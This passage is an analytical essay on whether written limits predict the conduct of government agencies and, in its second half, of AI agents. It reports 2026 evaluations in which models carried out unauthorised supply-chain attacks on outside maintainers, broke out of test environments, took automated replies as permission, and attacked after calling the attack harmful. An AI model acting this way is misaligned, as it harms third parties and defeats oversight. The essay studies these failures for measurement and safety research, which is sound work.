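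Veto players may help explain why the two studies of regulators differ. Gilardi found that countries with few veto players tend to give their regulators more independence on paper, perhaps because nothing else stops the next government from reversing a policy. Maggetti found that regulators were highly independent in practice where they had strong formal protection and the country had several veto players. So veto players seem to lower formal independence and raise actual independence. A simple comparison of 16 agencies would therefore understate the effect of the rules. Hanretty and Koop accounted for the number of veto players.

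Policy outcomes are an even worse test. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015), a blog post about national competition agencies, reports that the agencies' independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. But statutory rules affect inflation only by affecting the agency's independence, which affects its decisions, which affect prices. If each of these three links had a correlation of 0.5 and nothing else connected the rules to inflation, the rules and inflation would correlate at 0.5³, or about 0.13. Many other things also affect inflation, so finding no effect on it is weak evidence against the rules affecting independence.

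### Why practice departs from the text

The simplest reason statutory text may not predict what an agency does is the agency's capacity. Suppose a statute lets an agency inspect any of 10,000 factories at any time, and the agency has 20 inspectors who can each visit 50 factories a year. They could inspect each factory once a decade on average. Doubling the staff would give the agency far more room to act on its priorities without changing its score on an index of statutory discretion.

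Agencies can also gain more freedom than their statutes grant. Hanretty and Koop cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who traced the autonomy of some American agencies in the early twentieth century to the reputations they built and their wide networks of supporters. A politician who wanted to overrule such an agency had to fight its supporters too. Gilardi and Maggetti also report that older regulators tend to be more independent in practice.

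According to Hanretty and Koop, drafters in Commonwealth countries typically give ministers broad powers in case something unexpected happens. A coder who records such a power as a constraint may make the agency look much less free than it is from day to day. An unused power may still affect the agency, though, because the agency may be careful never to provoke the minister into using it. In other countries, politicians habitually ignore the provisions that protect an agency, so its score overstates its freedom.

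Presidents can change how independent an agency is without any change to its statute. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, published by the think tank AEI, describes an executive order in which President Trump told the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's. The order also subjects these agencies to the cost-benefit review that the White House had long applied to ordinary executive agencies. A coder who read only the statutes would give the agencies the same scores before and after the order.

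### The *Loper Bright* decision

Courts can do the same for every agency at once. The US Supreme Court did so in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which overruled *Chevron*, the Court's 1984 decision on ambiguous statutes.

The *Chevron* case was about the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole industrial plant as one source, so that a company could install a new boiler without a special permit if it cut pollution elsewhere in the plant. Environmental groups argued that each piece of equipment was a source. The Supreme Court found that Congress had not settled the point and accepted the agency's reading because it was reasonable. A later administration could have chosen the other reading, so the ambiguity gave the agency a choice.

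Under *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best. They may learn from the agency's view but do not have to accept it. The case was about whether a fisheries agency could make herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry, which the statute did not address. Judges must still respect explicit grants of discretion, such as when Congress tells an agency to set whatever limit it considers appropriate, but they decide where the agency's authority ends.

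The index does not reflect this change, which is a clear failure if it is supposed to track legal latitude over time. But Epstein and O'Halloran's coders counted provisions that delegate authority, not ambiguous wording, so the ruling mostly removed latitude that the index had never counted. The scores may therefore be closer to agencies' legal latitude now than before.

The effect of *Loper Bright* on agencies' conduct is harder to judge. The Supreme Court had not relied on *Chevron* since 2016, so agencies may have grown more cautious years before the ruling. The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions made under the doctrine still stand, and many of the agencies' older rules remain in force.

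### When legislators trust the agency

Even if written limits work perfectly, a scholar may find no correlation between discretion and misbehaviour, because legislators set tighter limits for agencies they distrust. Suppose a legislature wants two agencies to charge companies about $100 for an inspection. It trusts the first, which would like to charge $105, and distrusts the second, which would like to charge $160. So it allows the first a wide range of fees and the second a narrow one.

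| | Fee the agency wants | Range in the law | Fee it charges | Fee it would charge under the other agency's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted agency | $105 | $50–150 | $105 | $105 |
| Distrusted agency | $160 | $95–105 | $105 | $150 |

The statutory text matters a great deal for the distrusted agency, which would charge $45 more under the looser law (last column). But both agencies miss the legislature's target by $5, even though the trusted agency has ten times as much discretion. A scholar who compared discretion with divergence from what the legislature wanted would therefore find no relationship, and might wrongly conclude that the text doesn't matter.

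*Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* found that laws contained extra provisions after merit-system reforms, which is evidence that legislators write tighter laws when officials become more independent. If the tighter laws only partly offset that independence, a scholar could find that the most constrained agencies strayed furthest, even though the constraints didn't cause them to stray.

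Ríos-Figueroa and Staton describe a related problem with inferring power from conduct. A weak court can look powerful if it avoids cases the government cares about, because the government may then obey every decision the court makes. Agencies may likewise avoid decisions that would provoke the legislature, so their conduct can be as misleading about their actual discretion as the statutory text is.

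However, a defender of the index could use selection to explain away any weak correlation. The explanation deserves weight only where there is independent evidence that legislators trusted the agencies they gave latitude to.

### The case for measuring formal discretion anyway

Some scholars think the gap between text and practice is a reason to measure the text. Ruffing and Weinrich score the formal independence of EU agencies in *Mapping the European administrative space*. They argue that researchers must know how much room for manoeuvre an agency has before they can tell whether it is overstepping that room or leaving some of it unused. On this view, a weak correlation between formal and actual scores is itself a finding about agencies, and researchers need the formal scores to detect it.

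Ruffing and Weinrich point out that data on decisions and staff behaviour are hard to get for all the EU's agencies, so studies of practice usually cover only a few. Legal texts, by contrast, are available for every agency and year. The 38 agencies they count have operated under 70 regulations that legislators have amended 143 times, and researchers can score each version separately. Gilardi and Maggetti add that formal rules are the main thing politicians control when they delegate. Politicians can't give an agency a good reputation through legislation, but they can change the rules for dismissing its head.

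These are sound reasons to measure formal discretion, but they don't show that the existing scores measure it well. If the index deducts too little for an approval requirement, the agency will seem to be leaving its powers unused when it is only obeying the law. The formal and actual scores also need a common scale. Gilardi and Maggetti plot formal and actual independence against a line on which the two are equal, but a formal score of 0.6, based on terms of office and budget rules, may not represent the same amount of independence as an actual score of 0.6, based on party ties and contacts with politicians. Gastinger and Heldt avoid this difficulty by using one index for both.

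### A test when the president changes

A weak correlation between statutory text and agency behavior could mean that the text has no effect or that selection is hiding its effect. A change of president offers the best chance to tell which, because agencies get new leaders while their statutes mostly stay the same. Legislators who trusted the old leaders may regret the latitude they gave, but the new president can veto attempts to take it back.

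The two agencies that charge for inspections both charged $105, so the scholar could not tell from the fees whether the statutory text binds them. A new president might then appoint heads to both agencies who want to charge $160. If the text binds, the first agency will raise its fee to $150 and the second will stay at $105. If the text has no effect, both will charge $160.

A real study would do better to compare powers within one agency than to compare whole agencies. A team could find pairs of powers that the same agency has long held, one broad and one narrow, and have coders score them before anyone looks at the agency's decisions. The team would then measure how much fees, penalties or exemptions under each power changed when the new leaders arrived. Since both powers have the same agency and leaders, differences between agencies in skill or reputation could not explain the result.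 If the index predicts conduct well, decisions under powers with higher scores should change more.

One objection is that legislators may grant broad powers on the subjects where presidents disagree most. Decisions on those subjects would then change more whatever the text said. The team could reduce this problem by choosing pairs on which the old and new presidents' stated aims differ about equally, and by studying several changes of president in both directions.

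Court rulings offer another test, because legislators don't choose their timing. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes removed the legal force of veto clauses in many statutes at once. If those clauses had been restraining agencies, the agencies subject to them should have changed their behaviour more than other agencies did. If they didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the clauses might never have mattered or the agencies might have kept respecting them anyway.

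*Loper Bright* allows a similar comparison between rules that depend on an agency's reading of an ambiguous word and rules that depend on an explicit grant of authority. But President Trump took office less than seven months after the decision, so agencies' leadership changed soon after the law did. Researchers would need to compare the two kinds of rule within the same agency, and even then the new administration might have cared more about one kind than the other.

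## Whether written limits predict what AI agents do

A company can change an AI agent's written limits whenever it likes, while researchers who study government agencies have to wait for an election or a court ruling to change something. The company can also log every action the AI agent takes and enforce some of the limits with software. Written limits ought therefore to predict conduct better for AI agents than for government agencies.

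There are also good reasons to expect a worse fit. Two models can behave differently under the same configuration, and so can two versions of one model. The people who supervise an AI agent can stop paying attention while its written limits stay the same. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to both expectations. How well a written limit predicts behavior depends a lot on whether software enforces it or the model has to respect it.

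### Enforced limits and complete logs

Suppose a model attempts some forbidden act in a share *q* of its runs, and software blocks a share *e* of the attempts. The act then succeeds in this share of the runs:

*q*(1 − *e*)

If one model attempts the act in 29 percent of runs and another in 6 percent, their records differ by 23 percentage points when nothing blocks them. If software blocks 95 percent of attempts, the rates fall to about 1.5 and 0.3 percent, so someone who knew the settings but not the model could predict either rate fairly closely. If it blocks every attempt, the choice of model makes no difference. (The same *e* may not hold for both models, since a more capable one may find more of the gaps.)

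Predicting what an agent will do from its written limits requires knowing which settings are actually in force, and these may not be the ones people think they chose. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked models to break into a simulated company network. The institute disabled internet access, but a setup error let the models start further inside the network than intended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a more harmful mistake, in which a misconfiguration left a testing environment connected to the open internet and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It also mentions that OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and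 breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Enforcement can therefore fail because somebody set it up wrongly or because a model defeats it.

Complete logs let researchers investigate an AI agent's conduct by restarting it from an earlier point with different information, which nobody can do with a government agency. The best example followed an accident at UK AISI. The institute was running seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, when some of the models took action against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software whose maintainer had no connection with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used the log to restart the model from just before the attack with different information and observed what it did next,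 this time with a simulator in place of the internet.

The log shows what a model did more reliably than why it did it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra can also control that reasoning better. A researcher may be unable to tell from the log whether a model misread a limit or ignored it.

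### One text and several models

The July incident led UK AISI to build a test that comes close to holding the text fixed and changing the model. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a language model write 100 scenarios, each a difficult security exercise with a hidden file to find. The instructions list the networks in scope and a few systems out of scope. Internet access appears to have been left on by accident, and in most scenarios the model receives a summary of earlier work in which everything it tried failed. The test measures whether the model attacks open-source software unrelated to the exercise. Another AI model wrote all the replies from the simulated outside world, so the attacks reached nobody.

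Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to Help Net Security, while the older GPT-5.5 never did. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, but Astra and Sol faced the same scenarios, with the same instructions, tools and starting summary in each. Each of the 100 scenarios ran five times. Even if the repeats added no information, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap.

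Souly and colleagues had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the software that normally blocks this kind of activity. The classifiers are an enforced limit that would not appear in an operator's configuration. The figures therefore show what the models do without that limit and are not an estimate of how often a customer's AI agent would attack somebody.

Astra and Sol did not see quite the same text, because the simulator responded to what each model did and the conversations diverged after the first few steps. The two models may also have differed in whether they thought the scenarios were real. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran the scenarios on eight models, Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true. Sol did so in 24 percent. A model may behave worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. But Astra was not a reliable judge of what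 was fabricated. It called one string of characters fake because it thought the string was one character too short, when the length was correct.

The results for the eight models vary enormously:

| Model | Runs with an attempted out-of-scope attack | Main reason in its written reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
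| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A discretion index would give all eight the same score. The last column shows that identical conduct can also mislead. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a clean record, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. With better tools, it might act differently under the same written limits, just as an agency that seems restrained because it has no inspectors might act differently once it hired some.

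The table also shows that a company that replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would go from attacks in most runs to almost none without changing its configuration. The attack rate rose between GPT-5.5 and Astra, so the company can't assume that a newer model will be more obedient.

It is uncertain how much of Anthropic's improvement would carry over to ordinary work. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) in only 2 percent of runs. The later Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often, and models that identify a possible test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall in attacks reflects better alignment and how much reflects better detection of tests.

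### Silence and disobedience

UK AISI plainly never meant to authorise attacks on strangers, but it is less certain how clearly it had forbidden them. OpenAI explains that in the July exercise the institute left the internet on so that the AI agents could download tools, but did not tell them what they could and could not use it for. UK AISI has named this omission as a possible contributing cause.

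Souly and colleagues tested how much such an omission matters by adding one sentence to the task: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." They used the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. Astra carried out the full attack in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it.

This is good evidence that written limits affect conduct. It also shows that the headline figure of 29.2 percent combines two problems, disobedience and incomplete instructions. The four remaining attacks are clear disobedience, since the text left no gap to exploit. The institute could prevent most of the other attacks by writing complete instructions. With only 49 runs, the rate of disobedience on these ten scenarios could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 percent.

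The sentence would barely change the discretion index. In the invented purchasing configuration, a similar line would be the 21st provision and would match no type on the checklist, so *d* would fall from 0.257 to 0.245, or by about 5 percent. In the test, attacks fell by 84 percent. Some of the other 20 provisions presumably matter far less than this one, but the index can't be used to identify them.

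Clear text did not always keep the agent within its limits in tests by Souly and colleagues. In the original version of the ten scenarios, Astra sometimes attacked a target after writing that it was out of scope. Its justifications included that the attack was harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left. Souly and colleagues count such attacks as failures to follow instructions whether or not the model thought its surroundings were simulated. That seems right for judging compliance, but a model's belief about its surroundings still matters for predicting what it would do elsewhere.

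### When the developer's tests disagree

OpenAI's system card reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol, whereas UK AISI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI comparison, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

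Both results could be right. A model may respect limits on the kind of work its training covered, but break them when a task looks hopeless and a way around them is available. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The company also had an interest in a good result, but Socket notes that it published UK AISI's findings in its own system card, and one would expect a company protecting that interest to hide a bad comparison.

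The system card also reports that Astra scored 99.99 percent on tests of whether a model follows higher-ranked instructions when a user tries to override them. Astra still attacked outsiders in more than a quarter of UK AISI's runs. The tests probably did not predict this because nobody in those runs was trying to override an instruction. Astra had a goal and a list of permitted networks but no instruction about anything outside them, and tests of conflicting instructions do not cover what a model does when no instruction applies.

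Multiplying each score by the model's compliance rate might repair the index, but the rate would have to come from work much like the AI agent's own. Whether Sol or Astra complies more often depends on the test, so a rate measured on one kind of work could make predictions about another kind worse.

According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the protections that normally block supply chain attacks might not be enough for future models.

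### What a model answers and what it does

Asking a model whether its configuration permits an action takes much less work than running the agent and observing what it does. The answers would be a good substitute for observation if models acted on them.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with the log of the July incident. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, because the full record no longer fits in its context window. The investigators edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before its attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 steps or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

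After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This last result may exaggerate the problem, because operators would normally put such a limit in the standing instructions or the request, where a model should give it more weight.

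Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

This is a problem for any coding method that relies on a model's reading of its own instructions. A model might mark 50 purchasing tasks exactly as its owner would and then act differently in the middle of a job. Its marks would still help to check whether the instructions are clear, but they would be weak evidence of how it behaves. The owner would have to run the AI agent to find that out.

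### Supervision changes without an edit

How well an approval requirement limits an agent depends on who answers its requests. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, no person did. Every question a model asked got the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. On the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs. In 44 percent it treated the automatic reply as permission, sometimes after writing that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

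So a rule requiring the AI agent to ask first would have made Astra ask often but provided little protection. The same thing can happen at a company that hasn't changed any settings, if the manager who approves unusual orders stops reading them.

A formula from Azevedo's theory of oversight shows how much this could matter. If an AI agent gets a share *s* of its decisions right and a reviewer catches a share *c* of the mistakes, the share of good decisions after review is

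*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*

Suppose the purchasing agent gets 90 percent of unusual orders right and the manager catches 70 percent of the bad ones. Then about 3 percent of the orders that go through are bad. If the manager starts reading only one order in ten carefully, the catch rate drops to 7 percent and the share of bad orders roughly triples, to just over 9 percent, even though the model and the text haven't changed.

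The formula also shows why a company should be wary of good results. Azevedo calls it "masking" when a reviewer's corrections make an AI system look more competent than it is. In his worked example, the system is right about two-thirds of the time, but its record after review is 90 percent correct. A manager who saw only the second figure might decide that the AI agent no longer needs watching. These results come from theory and simulation. Only a study of real users can show how people's vigilance changes over months of good reports.

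### Latitude that goes unused

An AI agent can also do less than its written limits allow. Park argues that the range of recommendations a company can get from an AI depends partly on training that the company can neither see nor change. He tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, a food factory's contamination readings are below the legal limit but rising, and the managers can either keep producing and monitor the readings or stop until they find the cause. He ran each dilemma 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholder interests, a financial crisis and competition.

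GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cautious option in every neutral run of every dilemma. Under pressure, GPT's majority recommendation switched in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in 1 of 60. Park also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Where the raw version initially favoured caution, it switched in 20 of 30 cases, compared with 5 of 57 for the trained version.

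The vendors' models differ most when a decision affects third parties. GPT switched in 7 of 9 such cases and Claude in 1 of 9, while neither switched in cases about honesty or physical safety. A company that changed vendors could therefore gain or lose options that its own rules leave open.

Park describes the limit as a set of reachable behaviours. Write *p*₀ for the model's usual mix of answers in situation *x*, and *p* for some other mix. The behavioural feasible set is

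*F*(*x*) = {*p* : *D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) ≤ *κ*(*x*)}

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and *κ* is the distance that training allows the model to move. With two options, if the model usually picks the cautious one with probability *p*₀, then bringing it to an even split requires

*κ* ≥ −½ ln[4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)]

This is 0.51 when *p*₀ is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p*₀ is 0.99, so a recommendation that is nearly certain at the start is much harder to shift.

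Nobody can observe *κ*, which is the weak point in Park's argument. A high *p*₀ doesn't show that *κ* is small. For example, a model that replies to English questions in English 99.9 percent of the time will still switch to French when asked. Park's prompts described pressures on the company and asked what it should do, but none told the model that the company had authorised the riskier option. The experiment is good evidence that models leave latitude unused under simple prompts, but it is weaker evidence for Park's larger claim that better prompting cannot solve the problem, because he deliberately kept the prompts simple.

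Leaving latitude unused is sometimes reasonable. A sensible employee might stop a production line when contamination is rising, and a company that dislikes the advice can ignore it. But this complicates measurement, because a coder would count "may continue production while readings are within the legal limit" as a grant of authority even though the AI agent might never use it.

### Three failures in one score

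A text can permit more than its author meant, and an AI agent can go beyond what the text permits or use less latitude than it gives. These differences can nearly cancel out in a total score, as the errors did in the invented EU regulation.

Suppose the configuration lets the AI agent do 30 of the 50 purchasing tasks alone, and in practice it also does 30 alone. Both ratios are 0.60. A task-by-task comparison with what the company wanted might show this:

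| What went wrong | Tasks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The text lets the AI agent act alone, but the company wanted to be asked | 4 | Rewriting the text |
| The AI agent acts alone where the text tells it to ask or forbids the task | 5 | Enforcing the limit in software, or changing the model |
| The AI agent asks or refuses where the text lets it act alone | 5 | Saying more plainly that it may act, or changing the model |

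The last two rows cancel out in the total, and the first never enters it, because both scores take the text at its word.

A company that treated these as one problem could easily make matters worse. If it responded to the five oversteps with a page of stern warnings, the AI agent might start asking about tasks it used to handle well. If the company loosened the text to reduce needless questions, it might authorise more of what it never meant to allow. An AI agent that stayed exactly within a badly written text would pass every compliance test while doing the four things the company didn't want.

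### A validation study

To test whether a discretion index predicts conduct, researchers would need to score many configurations and run several models under each. They could reasonably start with purchasing, because the actions are easy to record and mistakes in a simulated shop lose no real money.

The researchers might collect 60 configurations from companies that already use purchasing agents and adapt them to one simulated system with the same suppliers, accounts and tools. Coders would calculate *d* for each configuration before anyone ran a model. The people who wrote the configurations would mark the 50 tasks to record what they meant, and independent readers would mark them from the text alone. Testing five models ten times on every combination of configuration and task would take 150,000 runs.

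Companies may write tighter rules for models they distrust, and in data from real deployments that habit could hide the effect of the rules, as can happen with statutes. Running every model under every configuration avoids this problem because the researchers decide which rules each model works under.

They then need a number for the range of actions an AI agent takes. One choice is the effective number of actions. If *p*ₐ is the share of a task's runs in which the AI agent takes action *a*, then

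*R* = 1/Σ*p*ₐ²

An AI agent that always buys from the same supplier has *R* = 1, and one that splits its orders equally among four suppliers has *R* = 4. A 90–10 split between two suppliers gives an *R* of about 1.2.

An AI agent with complete freedom might still buy from the cheapest supplier every time, so each of the ten runs should present the task in slightly different circumstances. In one run the cheapest supplier is late, and in another the department cares more about quality than price. An AI agent with latitude can adjust, while one without it will place the usual order or ask. The researchers should calculate *R* from permitted actions only and count oversteps separately, because otherwise a model that exceeds its limits would look like one that was given wide latitude.

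Evaluators should also record what the AI agent attempted before software or a reviewer stopped it. If the payment system blocks purchases over a spending limit, a log of completed purchases would make the model appear to follow the limit even when it had tried to exceed it.

Let *y* be the average of *R* over the 50 tasks for configuration *c* and model *m*. Then

*y*(*c*, *m*) = *μ* + *β*·*d*(*c*) + *u*(*c*) + *v*(*m*) + *w*(*c*, *m*) + error

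Here *μ* is a constant and *β* is how much conduct changes with the index. *u* is the effect of everything else about the configuration that applies to every model alike, *v* is a model's general boldness, and *w* is the part that depends on the pairing of text and model. Researchers can separate *w* from chance by repeating runs.

The size of *v* and *w* limits how well any score based on the text can predict conduct. Suppose that, after removing chance, differences between configurations account for 50 percent of the variation in *y*, differences between models for 30 percent and particular pairings for 20 percent. A perfect reading of the text could then correlate with conduct at most at √0.5, or about 0.71. An index that correlated at 0.35 would capture about a quarter of the variation that the text could predict, so a better index would be worth looking for. If configurations accounted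 for only 5 percent of the variation, improving the index would not be worth the effort.

Each configuration should also be tested in two versions, one that gives its spending cap and other limits as instructions and one that enforces as many of them as possible in software. Because *d* is the same for both, the index doesn't capture any difference in conduct between them. If enforced limits are the better predictors, oversteps should vary much less between models in the software version.

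The researchers should also compare the index with other predictors of what agents do, such as a word count, the share of tasks that independent readers mark "may do alone", and a guess from 1 to 10 by someone who has spent five minutes reading the configuration. If the guess predicted better than the index, the counting would be hard to justify.

Sixty configurations would make this a far stronger test than Gilardi and Maggetti could run with 16 agencies. A correlation above about 0.25 would be statistically significant, whereas theirs had to exceed about 0.5. Running the same configurations more times would measure each one's conduct more precisely but would not add texts to compare, so researchers with money left over should add configurations before they add runs.

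When a developer updates one of the models, the researchers could run the old and new versions under the same texts and see how well the old version's conduct predicts the new one's. They would also have to check whether the agents behave the same way in the simulation as in real use. Some of the 60 companies will have logs of real purchases made with the same configuration and model, and the researchers could see whether the configurations that allowed the widest range of actions in the simulated shop also did so in real purchases. Real logs contain few temptations to overstep, so this comparison would be a better test of everyday latitude than of rare, serious violations.
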